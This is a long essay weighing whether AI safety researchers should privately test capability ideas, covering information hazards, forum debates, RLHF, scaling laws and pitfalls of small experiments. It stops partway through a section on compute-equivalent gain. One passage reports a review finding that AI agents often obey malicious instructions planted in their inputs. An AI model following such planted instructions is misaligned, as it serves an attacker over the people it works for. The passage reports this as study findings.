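# Whether AI safety researchers should run private experiments to test their capability ideas

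## The choice a safety researcher faces

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause serious harm. Some of them come across ideas in their work that might also make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Usually only an experiment can show whether such an idea works. The researcher could find out by running one privately, but a success would also produce a proven method that other people could use in ways the researcher fears. Safety researchers have argued about whether to run such experiments, largely in the comment threads of two internet forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

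One of those threads is *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research*, on the AI Alignment Forum's *Privacy / Confidentiality / Secrecy* page. (Alignment is safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) A commenter whom another participant called Donald posed a hypothetical there. Suppose Donald had a way to make neural networks recognise inputs unlike anything in their training. Given a picture, the network would divide its confidence among "dog", "cat" and an extra answer meaning that the picture fits none of the kinds it has learned. Should Donald run a big, impressive test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to know personally whether the idea scales up, "and then tell no one?"

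### How a safety idea can raise capability

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers give it an example, such as a photograph labelled "dog", and it returns a probability for each possible label. A formula called the loss function scores how far those probabilities are from the right answer. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the score, and makes that change. Developers repeat this over millions of examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers, describes the aim as finding the parameters that minimise the loss. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the right answer is the next fragment of a text.

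Compute is the computing power that a training run or an experiment uses, and researchers count it in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A language model needs very roughly two FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text it reads or writes, and about six for each fragment it learns from. The compute for a large model is enormously expensive, so a method that gets the same behaviour from less compute is worth a great deal to whoever trains such models.

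Donald's hypothetical idea, a warning when an input is unfamiliar, would make an AI system safer and also make it a better product. An ordinary image classifier can't answer "I don't know". It has to spread its confidence over the categories from its training, so a picture of anything else still gets one of those labels. AI systems often misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and a warning would let a person or a monitoring program step in. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a real method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method takes the signals at one of the last layers of a trained network, deletes most of them (90%, for instance) and lightly adjusts the rest. With no retraining, this gave the best results of its time at spotting unfamiliar images on ImageNet, and it barely affected accuracy on familiar ones. The paper praises methods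 of this general type because they "improve model capability without the need to modify training", and the team released its code publicly.

Safety researchers have fought hardest over the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as alignment research, arguing that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have humans judging what a model does. RLHF also turned out to be useful beyond alignment. When OpenAI applied it in InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, according to *InstructGPT, and the arrival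 of RLHF*, a post on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site. The post recommended the work even to people who cared only about capability. By the rule of thumb above, the smaller model needs under 3 billion operations per fragment of text, compared with about 350 billion for the larger one.

Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about how much RLHF sped up the field. One took it to be roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Someone replied that its effect was modest and guessed that ordinary training on good dialogues would have done about as well. Another comment put the effect of ChatGPT, which set Google and Microsoft racing each other, on a par with some $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. These are all guesses, and the last is about a product rather than a technique. Still, they show that people could not agree on the effect of a method even after it was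 used in a famous product. Someone in Donald's position could therefore learn from a private test that an idea works and still not know how much it would speed up the field.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, raises the same worry, though with less past evidence to support it. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a forum post, describes two ways it might help capability: by letting developers make small improvements to existing designs, or by leading someone to a new and better kind of model. The author doubted that most interpretability tools were fast enough to help with small improvements, but acknowledged that tools for visualising a training run often do. The author was less sure about the second route, and could imagine an interpretability team publishing one striking result that the rest of the field would rush to exploit.

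Safety and capability are different things, though people on the forums sometimes come close to equating them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found the two only partly correlated. How often an agent uses its software tools correctly is largely independent of how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in its inputs, and safety training made agents less vulnerable to such instructions by more than general gains in capability would predict. A researcher therefore has to consider what other effects each idea might have.

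### The terms of the debate

A capability idea is a proposed change to how people build, train or use AI that might make it more powerful or cheaper. Capability work is research that has that effect if it succeeds. Safety work is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. One project can be both, because safety work is defined by its intention and capability work by its results. Donald's ImageNet test would be safety work because of its purpose, and it would also be capability work if the method made classifiers more useful.

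In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may do harm or enable someone to do it. Because the definition includes information that only might spread, a result on one researcher's laptop can already qualify. The definition covers only true information, so an idea that does not work is not an information hazard in this sense, and the researcher does not know before testing an idea whether it is one. Bostrom also saw that a well-meaning person might create such a hazard, because whoever has a good idea "will be tempted to share it".

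Forum writers often use a different word, "exfohazard". *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* proposed it because many people had come to use "infohazard" for information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler for a novel. The post sought a separate word for information that might even benefit the person who knows it but would leave everyone else worse off if it spread, such as a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials. It settled on "exfohazard" after trying "sociohazard" and "outfohazard". A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* defined the word as information that should not be leaked. One reader of the original post objected that people in biodefence use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and saw no reason for them to give it up. Capability ideas are exfohazards if they are hazards at all, since learning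 that one works doesn't harm the researcher. Bostrom's term also covers them.

### What the researcher can do

Someone with an untested capability idea has roughly five options. "AI lab" here means a company or institute that trains the most capable models.

| Option | If the idea works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Nobody gets the safety benefit until someone else has the same idea | The researcher has saved some time |
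| Assume it works and stay silent | The idea stays with the researcher, who also avoids publishing anything that points towards it | The researcher guards a dud, perhaps for years, and may hold back harmless work |
| Test it privately | The researcher knows, and now has code and results that could leak | The researcher can stop worrying, provided the test was right |
| Take it to an AI lab | The lab can use it for safety, for capability or for both | Some people at the lab waste some time |
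| Publish it untested | Anyone can pick it up, though many will ignore an idea without results | Readers gain little, and one of them may explain why it fails |

A researcher who drops an idea looks the same from outside as one who stays silent because they assume it works. But the first forgets about the idea and may give it away in passing a year later, while the second has to treat it as a secret and keep checking new work against it.

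*how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* is a real example of publishing an idea with little testing. It proposes a method for Donald's own problem, which one reader found hard to judge from results on four images. Someone else pointed to six existing methods, and the author replied that all of them either needed a dataset or relied on the familiar fact that classifiers are less confident about strange inputs. By the author's account, another person then reproduced the method in language models. By publishing, the author got criticism and a replication but gave up any say over who ran the next experiment, which is a good trade when the idea is harmless.

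### The dilemma

The best option in the table depends on whether the idea works. If it fails, the researcher can drop it or publish it with almost no downside, and secrecy is wasted effort. If it works, publishing might speed up everyone who builds AI, so staying silent or carefully approaching a lab looks much better. The basic case for testing is that the researcher doesn't otherwise know whether the idea works. In the post that opened Donald's thread, the author leaned the same way, expecting most secrecy to last only until someone had tried the idea on a limited use.

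A successful test changes what there is to keep secret. Before the test, the researcher has only an argument that the idea might work. Afterwards there is working code, a measured result and the researcher's confidence that the idea works, and any of these can spread to other people. Suppose the researcher thinks the idea has a one in ten chance of working. Nine times out of ten, an accurate test would remove a worry and use some compute. The other time, it would confirm the worry and add to the danger, by producing knowledge that is more dangerous than the untested idea.

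A private experiment creates only part of the danger from a capability idea. Some of the danger already existed, because a true idea can occur to several people and the researcher's silence does not stop the others. The added danger depends on how much more people would learn from a working result than from a plausible argument, and on how well the researcher can keep the result secret.

### Who faces it

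Researchers face this dilemma only if they see faster AI progress as a downside, and people in and around AI disagree about whether it is one.

Those who want AI to slow down mostly argue that developers are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that every month of acceleration leaves safety researchers and governments a month less to catch up. They disagree about whether any acceleration is acceptable. In *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the AI lab Anthropic, one commenter would let the company advance the frontier of capability as long as it made substantial progress elsewhere each time. Another replied that it should not advance the frontier at all, and that anyone who speeds up an arms race for the sake of alignment research should be very sure that the research requires it.

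People on the other side expect large benefits from AI and see delay as a loss to everyone who would have had them sooner. Some people who take the risks seriously also resist slowing down. They say that if cautious researchers hold back, incautious ones will build the most advanced systems, and that some acceleration is worth accepting to get tools that let everybody inspect their models.

In a comment, Donald recalled a rule of thumb that falls between these positions, that research is good if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than the average for all current research. A simple model, close to one that came up later in the thread, explains the rule. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once the world has done *C* units of capability work, and the world produces *r* units of safety work for each unit of capability work. A new project adds *s* units of safety work and *c* units of capability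 work. The rest of the world then does only *C* − *c* units of capability work before AI becomes dangerous, and produces *r*(*C* − *c*) units of safety work in that time. Total safety work when AI becomes dangerous is *rC* + (*s* − *rc*), so the project helps exactly when *s*/*c* is greater than *r*. Since much of the world's AI research is pure capability work, *r* is small, and nearly any project that includes some safety work passes.

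The model assumes that progress comes in interchangeable units that add up, which Donald and others in the thread doubted. If safety depends on a few particular insights that take years to find, a project that brings the deadline forward without supplying any of them does harm, however good its ratio. One reply to Donald added that a better ratio "just isn't a sufficient condition to not die". Someone who trusts the rule has little reason to hesitate over running the ImageNet test, or even over publishing it. Someone who thinks no acceleration is tolerable will leave the idea alone. Donald's question is hard for people in between, who would accept some acceleration in exchange for a safety benefit but do not know whether this idea would provide one.

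## The argument for trying the idea, premise by premise

The case for running Donald's ImageNet test, or any private test like it, rests on four premises:

1. Most capability ideas fail, or somebody already knows them.
2. Whoever has the idea cannot tell by thought alone whether it is an exception.
3. Not knowing is costly. The researcher guards worthless secrets, misjudges how fast AI will progress and misses a chance to learn.
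4. If a result turns out to be dangerous, the researcher can keep it back.

If all four premises are true, a private test will usually remove a worry and occasionally leave the researcher with a secret to keep. The premises come from several people, most of whom wrote in one LessWrong discussion soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The discussion began with Rob Bensinger's post *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, which set out the views of Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Soares wanted everyone to stop work that might bring AGI closer until people understood alignment better. He thought even one person holding back would help, whatever everyone else did.

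A commenter called 307th thought this was bad advice for most of the people likely to follow it. 307th wrote that they would do better to spend some time trying to beat the record on Atari video games, a standard test for AI that learns by trial and error. While learning about AI, 307th constantly had ideas for improving it and tried them out. Usually the ideas didn't work, had already been done, or were more complicated than they had looked. 307th learned a great deal this way, and thought that someone too wary to try would understand AI much less well and worry more that AGI was close, without having delayed it at all.

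Another commenter agreed that people should try out their ideas, even ones that somewhat resembled capability work, but not that they should set out to do capability research. The commenter's suggestion for anyone who stumbled on a real insight was to "put it into your filing cabinet and walk away". 307th had similarly suggested that people not publish anything that worried them.

### Most ideas fail

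307th was describing one person's experience, but people who disagree with 307th about other things have had similar experiences. The filing-cabinet commenter thought most first ideas in machine learning would fail, partly because newcomers are overconfident and partly because the field's results are often counterintuitive. In 2024, a user called leogao made the same point about professionals, saying that most papers make no real progress and that finding an idea that helps capability much takes a lot of insight.

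leogao was answering Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, who asked researchers to discuss their ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Leake heads research at Orthogonal, an organisation that works on the theory of agents and their goals. The replies to that post contain much of the best material on both sides.

A rough count of large successes is available too. Around the start of 2025, LawrenceC, in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, listed about seven breakthroughs from the previous ten years:

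- connections that let signals skip layers of a network
- the transformer, the design behind today's language models
- RLHF and related methods
- the hypothesis that bigger models trained on more data keep getting better
- having a model write out its reasoning
- very large models that use only part of themselves on each input
- reinforcement learning that trains models to reason

LawrenceC, who works at the AI evaluator METR, wrote the list from memory and included only ideas that succeeded. Still, thousands of researchers spent those ten years trying ideas, so any one researcher's next idea is very unlikely to belong on the list.

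The premise is about how often ideas succeed, but the danger also depends on how much they do when they succeed. Suppose a researcher has a hundred ideas. Ninety-five do nothing, four would each bring dangerous AI closer by a day, and one would bring it closer by six months. The researcher will correctly find that ideas almost never matter, but about 98% of the total harm comes from a single idea, and a long run of harmless failures is little evidence about that one.

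A commenter who replied to Leake anticipated this defence. Leake might say that capability insights are extremely long-tailed, meaning that a few of them account for nearly all the progress, so a record without examples proves little. The commenter wanted a further argument, because most insights in machine learning have been useless or misleading and experiments make up the bulk of capability work. The commenter also thought that very few capability insights, if any, had come out of alignment research. The challenge is fair, and it should lower anyone's estimate of what an idea is worth without follow-up experiments. But RLHF is on LawrenceC's list, and Christiano worked on it as alignment research. Even if its effect was as modest as some people think, safety researchers have come close enough to producing one of the rare important insights for the worry to be reasonable.

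The kind of idea matters as well. Soares observed in *A note about differential technological development* that unusual research is less likely to bring AGI closer, but that when it does, the effect is larger. A mainstream idea tends to occur to someone else within months or a few years, so one person's discovery of it makes less difference. 307th's failed ideas came up while learning standard deep learning, and other people had already tried many of them. Those failures are weak evidence about an unusual idea from a little-studied part of alignment theory.

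Another forum participant said the worst successes to publish would be a method that drastically cut the compute needed for a given level of capability, or one that made AI systems much better at planning and acting on their own over long periods. A researcher can often tell in advance whether an idea aims at one of these, as a faster training method does and Donald's idea does not.

### Thinking and reading before testing

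The history of deep learning supports the premise that thought alone can't pick out the good ideas. A commenter who endorsed leogao's reply noted that some methods worked for reasons arguably different from the ones their inventors gave, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent. Other ideas were brilliant but led almost nowhere. The commenter's example was much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which keep track of a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single one. If experts with good arguments were wrong this often, one researcher's argument for an untested idea can't be strong evidence that it will work.

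Testing a capability idea is often simple. A developer can make one change to how a language model trains and see whether the loss goes down, as noted in the long reply to Leake. Alignment researchers have no test this simple for many of their own questions, such as whether a theory of how AI systems might deceive people makes sense.

However, the researcher can search the literature as well as think. Two of 307th's three common outcomes were that the idea failed and that someone had already done it, and a search will often reveal the second without any experiment. Reading is also much safer than experimenting, since finding an idea in a published paper adds nothing to what the world knows. For the out-of-distribution method in the previous section, a reader pointed out six existing methods. A researcher who wants to keep an idea quiet can't ask readers for that kind of help, but can still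 search the literature before experimenting.

Reading published work may not reveal whether an idea is new, because AI labs keep many of their methods secret. The commenter who endorsed leogao's reply pointed out that people outside the labs find it hard to know where the frontier is, and so naturally overestimate how new their insights are. An experiment has the same limitation, because it might show that a method works, but the result looks the same whether nobody has ever tried the method or three labs have used it for a year. So a successful test can settle only half of the first premise, and the researcher still doesn't know whether the secret is worth keeping.

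### What it costs not to know

The premise about costs has three parts, which are not equally strong.

**Needless secrecy.** leogao thought alignment discussion suffered greatly because people were scared to say things, and that it was worse when they were scared even to think about capability. Another critic of Leake wrote that the best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy".

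A user addressed as Ryan in the thread tried to quantify the harm of not publishing. Ryan assumed that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability research would grow by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their speed, safety research would fall by 50%. Someone replied that safety work can be unusually useful for capability, citing RLHF, but Ryan doubted that example.

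Ryan was arguing about a whole field that stops publishing, which is very different from one person keeping one idea quiet. If the idea is a new way to initialise a network (to set its parameters before training starts) and the researcher's real work is on detecting deception, the researcher loses almost nothing by treating the idea as dangerous by default. They can write it down somewhere safe, or not write it down, and carry on without anyone needing to know whether it works. The researcher loses more as the number of such ideas grows and as they overlap more with the researcher's safety work. 307th had ideas constantly, and someone like that who treated each one as a secret would soon have little left to talk about. Donald would give up a safety tool by staying silent about a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

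**Distorted forecasts.** 307th expected people who never test their ideas to think that AGI is closer than it is. Someone with ten untested ideas might believe that each would halve the compute a model needs. If all ten worked and their effects multiplied, the model would need about a thousandth of the compute. If tests showed that only one worked, it would need half. People choose careers and push for policies based on when they expect AGI, so the error could matter.

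But the researcher can correct most of it without a test, by learning how often other people's ideas fail and discounting accordingly. Personal experience can also mislead in the other direction, because one person's failed ideas are weak evidence of what a whole field with enormous computing power will achieve. In the same thread, 307th thought AGI was probably still a long way off, because AI had been slow to learn to play games from raw images and ChatGPT had turned out worse than 307th expected. 307th was unsure about this and planned to watch how GPT-4 did. Language models have since improved far faster than that comment suggested.

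**Lost skill.** This is the best part of 307th's case, since a safety researcher who doesn't understand how AI systems learn will probably propose things that can't work. The filing-cabinet commenter agreed that researchers need experience but suggested getting it by reimplementing existing results and exploring how robust they are. Doing that requires writing the code, finding the bugs and discovering how much a result depends on details that the paper barely mentions. This work poses very little risk, because the results are already public.

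307th might answer that copying doesn't teach a person how often their own hunches fail. 307th saw a huge difference between reading about what worked and thinking up something new to try. A researcher can still learn some of this by taking a published method, predicting in writing how a change that others have already tested will affect it, running the experiment, and only then reading what they found. A few dozen rounds of this would train the same judgement without producing anything new.

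The skill argument also depends on the researcher doing the work. In an exchange with LawrenceC, Håvard Tveit Ihle described an automated benchmark in which language models attempt small machine-learning tasks. With models from 2024, a typical run took 5 to 15 minutes, and the most expensive model cost about $2 a run. LawrenceC guessed that a person with an AI coding assistant would need less than an hour for each task. AI agents have become much better since then. A researcher who gives an agent a capability idea and reads the result that evening will learn whether the idea worked, but very little about how to do research.

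### The filing cabinet

Whoever relies on the filing cabinet assumes both that the researcher can keep a result secret and that the researcher will still want to.

The post that started the discussion already gave a reason to doubt the first premise. Rob Bensinger wrote that information can leak over time, so unpublished capability work still brings AGI closer on average, though potentially by a lot less. He also advised against announcing that something can be done while withholding how. A researcher who says "I tried it and I can't talk about it" comes close to doing this.

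Timing is also a problem, because the researcher promises to withhold a dangerous result before having one. The promise is harder to keep once the researcher has working code and perhaps the best result of a career. leogao thought that a high-level idea has little value compared with knowing which ideas are correct. If so, a successful test produces the knowledge other people would want.

The filing-cabinet commenter recognised part of this problem. The commenter thought people whose jobs require publications shouldn't seek out work on the critical path to more capable AI, since they would need to publish the result. The advice therefore fits an independent researcher or a hobbyist much better than a doctoral student. It also fits an insight found by accident better than one found by searching, and a private experiment to test a capability idea is a deliberate search.

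Waiting also keeps the researcher's options open. They can still test the idea next year, when safety methods may be better or a lab may have published the same thing, but they can't unlearn a result. This is a reason to delay whenever nothing depends on the answer yet, even for someone who fully trusts that the results would stay private.

### "You're basically doing capabilities"

The hardest objection to the whole argument came from a commenter who shared much of its outlook and had endorsed leogao's reply. The commenter thought people exaggerated how dangerous their insights were, and warned that anyone too scared to investigate an insight might keep overrating it. Although this seems to support testing, the commenter drew a different conclusion.

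The commenter argued that the ideas that help capability tend to be practical, such as a better way to initialise a network, a way to keep the processors busier or some other simple trick that improves training. These ideas become valuable once somebody has checked them in small or medium-sized experiments, and it's hard to do all that by accident in the course of safety research. Even if a safety researcher happens on an insight while studying a network's internals, "going out of your way to test your capability ideas" ought to be an obvious sign that "you're basically doing capabilities". The commenter then asked whether such people should instead be doing the safety work they say they want to do.

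This objection holds whether or not the idea works, the result leaks or anyone misuses it, because the researcher loses the time regardless. With ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, an hour moved from safety to capability takes ten times as large a share of the safety field's time as it adds to the capability field's. An evening's test is a trivial loss, but the six months at Atari that 307th recommended to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, would be a serious loss if the work taught him nothing he could use.

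In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares distinguished work that many people can do in parallel from serial work, where each step has to wait for the last. He thought alignment was short of serial work in particular. If he is right, the loss is larger, because nobody can make up the months that a researcher doing serial work spends elsewhere.

A newcomer commenting on Bensinger's post responded to the charge of doing capability work. The commenter saw no way that six months of studying reinforcement learning and transformers could have brought AGI closer, because none of it was public or went beyond what humanity could already do. In this view, capability work means advancing the state of the art, which most machine-learning work does not do. *Request*, a later post asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities, drew a similar line. In its comments, someone who asked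 about jobs was told that pushing the frontier is dangerous but making products with existing AI is not.

This reply is right about study, reproductions and ideas that fail, so safety researchers needn't stay away from ordinary machine learning. It doesn't help in the most important case, where the idea is new and works. In that case, "below the state of the art" could describe the model or the method. A small model trained with a better method may score far below the best model in the world, yet the method may be better than anything used to train the best model. The small InstructGPT model showed what a method could do for much bigger ones. A researcher who tests an idea on a laptop will never beat a lab's best model, but can't infer from this that the method is harmless.

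307th also replied that one bright doctoral student who avoids capability work delays AGI by "about zero". The filing-cabinet commenter rejected this argument because it would apply equally to most people working on most hard problems, including alignment, where their expected effect is also about zero. 307th also guessed that progress would slow by 5 to 10% if a fifth of capability researchers left the field. That is a quarter to a half of the 20% their numbers would suggest, which implies that each person's effect is small but well above zero.

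Soares offered a more promising defence in the discussion of *Request*. He was asking people to stop pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose", not asking alignment researchers to avoid everything that might have that effect. Donald would meet this standard, because an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is a safety tool, and finding out whether it is a good one requires a test. A safety researcher who tests a faster training method just to see whether it works has a weaker defence. The defence would be stronger if some safety plan depended on the answer, for example if success would persuade the researcher to abandon one project for another. If the researcher would do the same thing next whatever the result, the objection still applies.

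Soares's standard relies on people judging their own purposes honestly. M. Y. Zuo objected that no reader of the request would recognise themselves as its target, since each would claim to be only "occasionally mournfully incurring a negative externality". Another reader thought this was a good point and that the qualifications offered a handy rationalisation, but still expected the request to have a substantial effect.

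### What a success does to the researcher

So far, we have assumed that the researcher's aims stay the same regardless of the test's result, but a success could change them in at least three ways.

One reason to try the idea is curiosity. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a page on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site, lists reasons people are drawn to capability work. One near the top is that it is often more fun or more tangible, since the loss curve goes down, the outputs get more realistic and new abilities appear. Alignment researchers often wait months to find out whether they were asking a sensible question. Someone who has just seen their own idea lower a loss curve has good reason to want to see it happen again.

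Career rewards push in the same direction. The page also mentions competition among the big companies and economic value, which motivates individuals and brings in funding. A safety researcher gets none of this by keeping a result private. Sharing it could bring a job offer or a well-cited paper, so the researcher may find it easy to decide that the method isn't so dangerous after all, or that some lab must already have it. The second belief is especially convenient because no experiment can rule it out.

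A researcher whose small test succeeds will also be tempted to try the method on something bigger. Donald was already thinking of a "big, impressive test" before running any test. LawrenceC put the price of renting an H100, a chip much used for AI, at about $2 an hour, so a hundred hours cost about $200. If each new run uses ten times as much compute as the last, the next two cost $2,000 and $20,000. At some point most individuals need a grant, an employer or a friend at a lab to continue, so the researcher may end up revealing the method to pay for the next run without ever having decided to reveal it.

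The evidence for these effects is thin. The list from the alumni site is one writer's opinion. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* argued more generally that most of the ways capability work might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for any conclusion about whether a project does good on balance, and will want to conclude that their own does. This is plausible and fits what psychologists call motivated reasoning, but the commenter did not study researchers who had succeeded at something. Measuring the effect would require asking safety researchers about their intentions before a private test and following them afterwards, which is hard to do because the tests are private.

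*Anonymous advice*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collected 11 replies on whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capability. The replies came from people whose work the organisation respected, and it thought the replies represented a wider range of views reasonably well. It said that reasonable people disagree on the question. The replies concern jobs, where colleagues and salaries can influence a person every day, so at most they suggest how a much milder exposure, such as a private experiment, might affect a researcher.

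307th thought safety researchers were mostly biased the other way, toward too much caution. In a later discussion, 307th suggested that they fear making things worse more than they value making things better, that they feel responsible for harm from acting but not from holding back, and that fear makes uncertain harms look likely and uncertain benefits look doubtful. In *307th's Shortform*, 307th complained that the alignment community had come to worry about AI timelines (how soon powerful AI will arrive) when it was supposed to worry about risk. These too are one person's impressions. If they are accurate, though, the same researcher could be too timid before the test, out of fear, and too bold after it, out of pride and curiosity about the result.

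It therefore makes sense for a researcher to decide before the test what to do if it succeeds. The researcher could write down how much compute the test may use, what result would count as dangerous and what will happen to the code in that case, then give the note to a colleague who will ask about it later. These commitments would be harder to reinterpret because a second person would remember them. But the colleague would also know that the experiment exists, and a researcher who wanted complete secrecy would have to weigh that against the benefit.

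## What a small experiment can show

To decide in advance what result would count as dangerous, the researcher has to know what a result would mean. Almost any experiment that one person can pay for uses far less compute than the systems the idea might improve. The researcher may test the idea on a model with ten million parameters, but the danger depends on whether it would help a model thousands of times larger.

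A small experiment can give a false positive, where an idea looks good in the test but wouldn't work at full scale. The researcher then keeps a worthless idea secret. A false negative, where an idea looks useless in the test but would work at full scale, is more dangerous because the researcher may then talk freely about the idea.

### Scaling laws and hyperparameters

Developers predict how well a large model will do by training small ones and fitting a formula called a scaling law to the results. The most common version predicts the loss *L* of a language model that has *N* parameters and has learned from *D* fragments of text:

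*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

The developer trains models of several sizes and finds the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* that best fit their losses. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If *a* is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth. To compare two methods, the developer fits a curve for each and extends both curves to the size of interest.

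The loss also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training. The learning rate sets how far gradient descent moves the parameters at each step. The batch size is how much text the model processes between steps, and weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. The best values vary with the method and the size of the model, so developers look for them by training the same model many times with different settings, a process called tuning.

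Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning a scaling law needs. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but predicted larger models poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Other choices that researchers have argued about for years, such as which parameters to count, made much less difference.

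Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss (a measure of how well the model predicts text), compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At the smaller size, someone who tries 4 random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding one that good. With 16 the chance is 73%, and with 64 it is over 99%. A margin of 0.1 bits is generous, since the difference between two methods is often much smaller.

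Many researchers had concluded that models this small were too unreliable to learn from. Lourie and colleagues attribute the unreliability to how the models were tuned. If they are right, researchers with small budgets can still learn from small models. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so 256 runs would take at most eleven days. But a researcher who tries an idea once or twice in an evening, with the code's default settings, will learn very little.

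### How weak tuning misleads

A bad idea can look good when the researcher compares it with a badly tuned version of the old method. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, examined a recent proposal to weaken weight decay over the course of training with Muon, a procedure that developers use in place of ordinary gradient descent. When both versions used the same settings, the old one needed 1.52 times as much compute to match the new one. After Xin tuned each version separately, the figure fell to 1.03. The shared settings had made weight decay too strong for both versions, and this hurt the old one more.

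*Tune the Baseline First* also gives a reason not to dismiss small gains. The advantage that survived tuning appeared in all four repetitions at the smallest size, and it grew by about 40% as the number of parameters active on each fragment of text rose from 1.9 million to 15 million. The trend may not continue, because it was measured at only three sizes, two of them with a single run per setting. Xin did all this on one T4, an old and cheap chip.

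Professional researchers also tune the standard method too little when they compare it with a new one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a comparison of 11 training procedures, traced many published speedups to insufficient tuning. The best alternatives to the standard procedure were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Other people could check those speedups because they were public. If an experiment stays private, no outsider will point out that the researcher spent far longer tuning the new method than the old one.

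Weak tuning can also make a good idea look bad, because a researcher who changes the method but keeps the old settings may be testing it with settings that suit it poorly. For years, researchers thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites later work that found very little difference between the two with the right hyperparameters.

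Ideas about training data have this problem too. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset, one with more of its duplicate text removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. They addressed this by using a learning rate far below the normal one. The small model then ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as a fully tuned model with a billion parameters did. They showed this only for choosing between datasets, so the method may not work for testing a new network design.

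### Noise, and what to measure

Even with perfect tuning, two runs of the same method give different results, because each starts from random parameters and trains on the text in a random order. Scores also vary within a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7% across the last 30 saved copies of models with a billion parameters. A one-point win on that test would therefore be almost no evidence that a new method is better.

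They also measured how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger models do. Small models were more reliable guides on tests where the spread in scores was large compared with this random wobble. Neither the spread nor the wobble alone predicted much about their reliability. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), at the sizes most academics can afford, random variation and scores close to guessing can almost completely hide differences between designs.

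Loss is a smoother measure than a test score, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that two models trained on the same data, with the same loss, have the same abilities even if their designs differ. *Physics of Language Models* argues that loss reveals little about particular skills, such as combining two facts from a text, and that comparing losses may miss the better design for reasoning. Both could be right, because Lourie and colleagues checked their assumption on tasks easy enough for small models to show some ability, while nearly every model in *Physics of Language Models* did no better than guessing on the simplest version of the two-fact task. So a researcher can use loss to find out whether a method makes training more efficient in general, but it is a poor test of an idea meant to help a model reason.

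### Extending the curve

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on whether a Transformer's normalisation layers should go before or after each main block of computation, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. They trained well over a thousand models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter models would need. They concluded, as the field had, that putting the layers before each block was better.

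Lourie and colleagues got conflicting results depending on how they fitted their curves. When they gave each design its own value of *E*, the loss that remains at infinite size, the second design appeared to overtake the first at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they made the two designs share one value, it never did. Small models are still far from that final loss, so the estimates of *E* varied wildly from one sample of runs to another. They preferred the first design because it was ahead at the sizes they had measured and was easier to tune. This is sensible, but they knew the right answer before they started. A researcher with a new idea would not know it, and might have believed the curve that favored the second design.

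### Ideas that grow with scale

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 250, the gain is 4.

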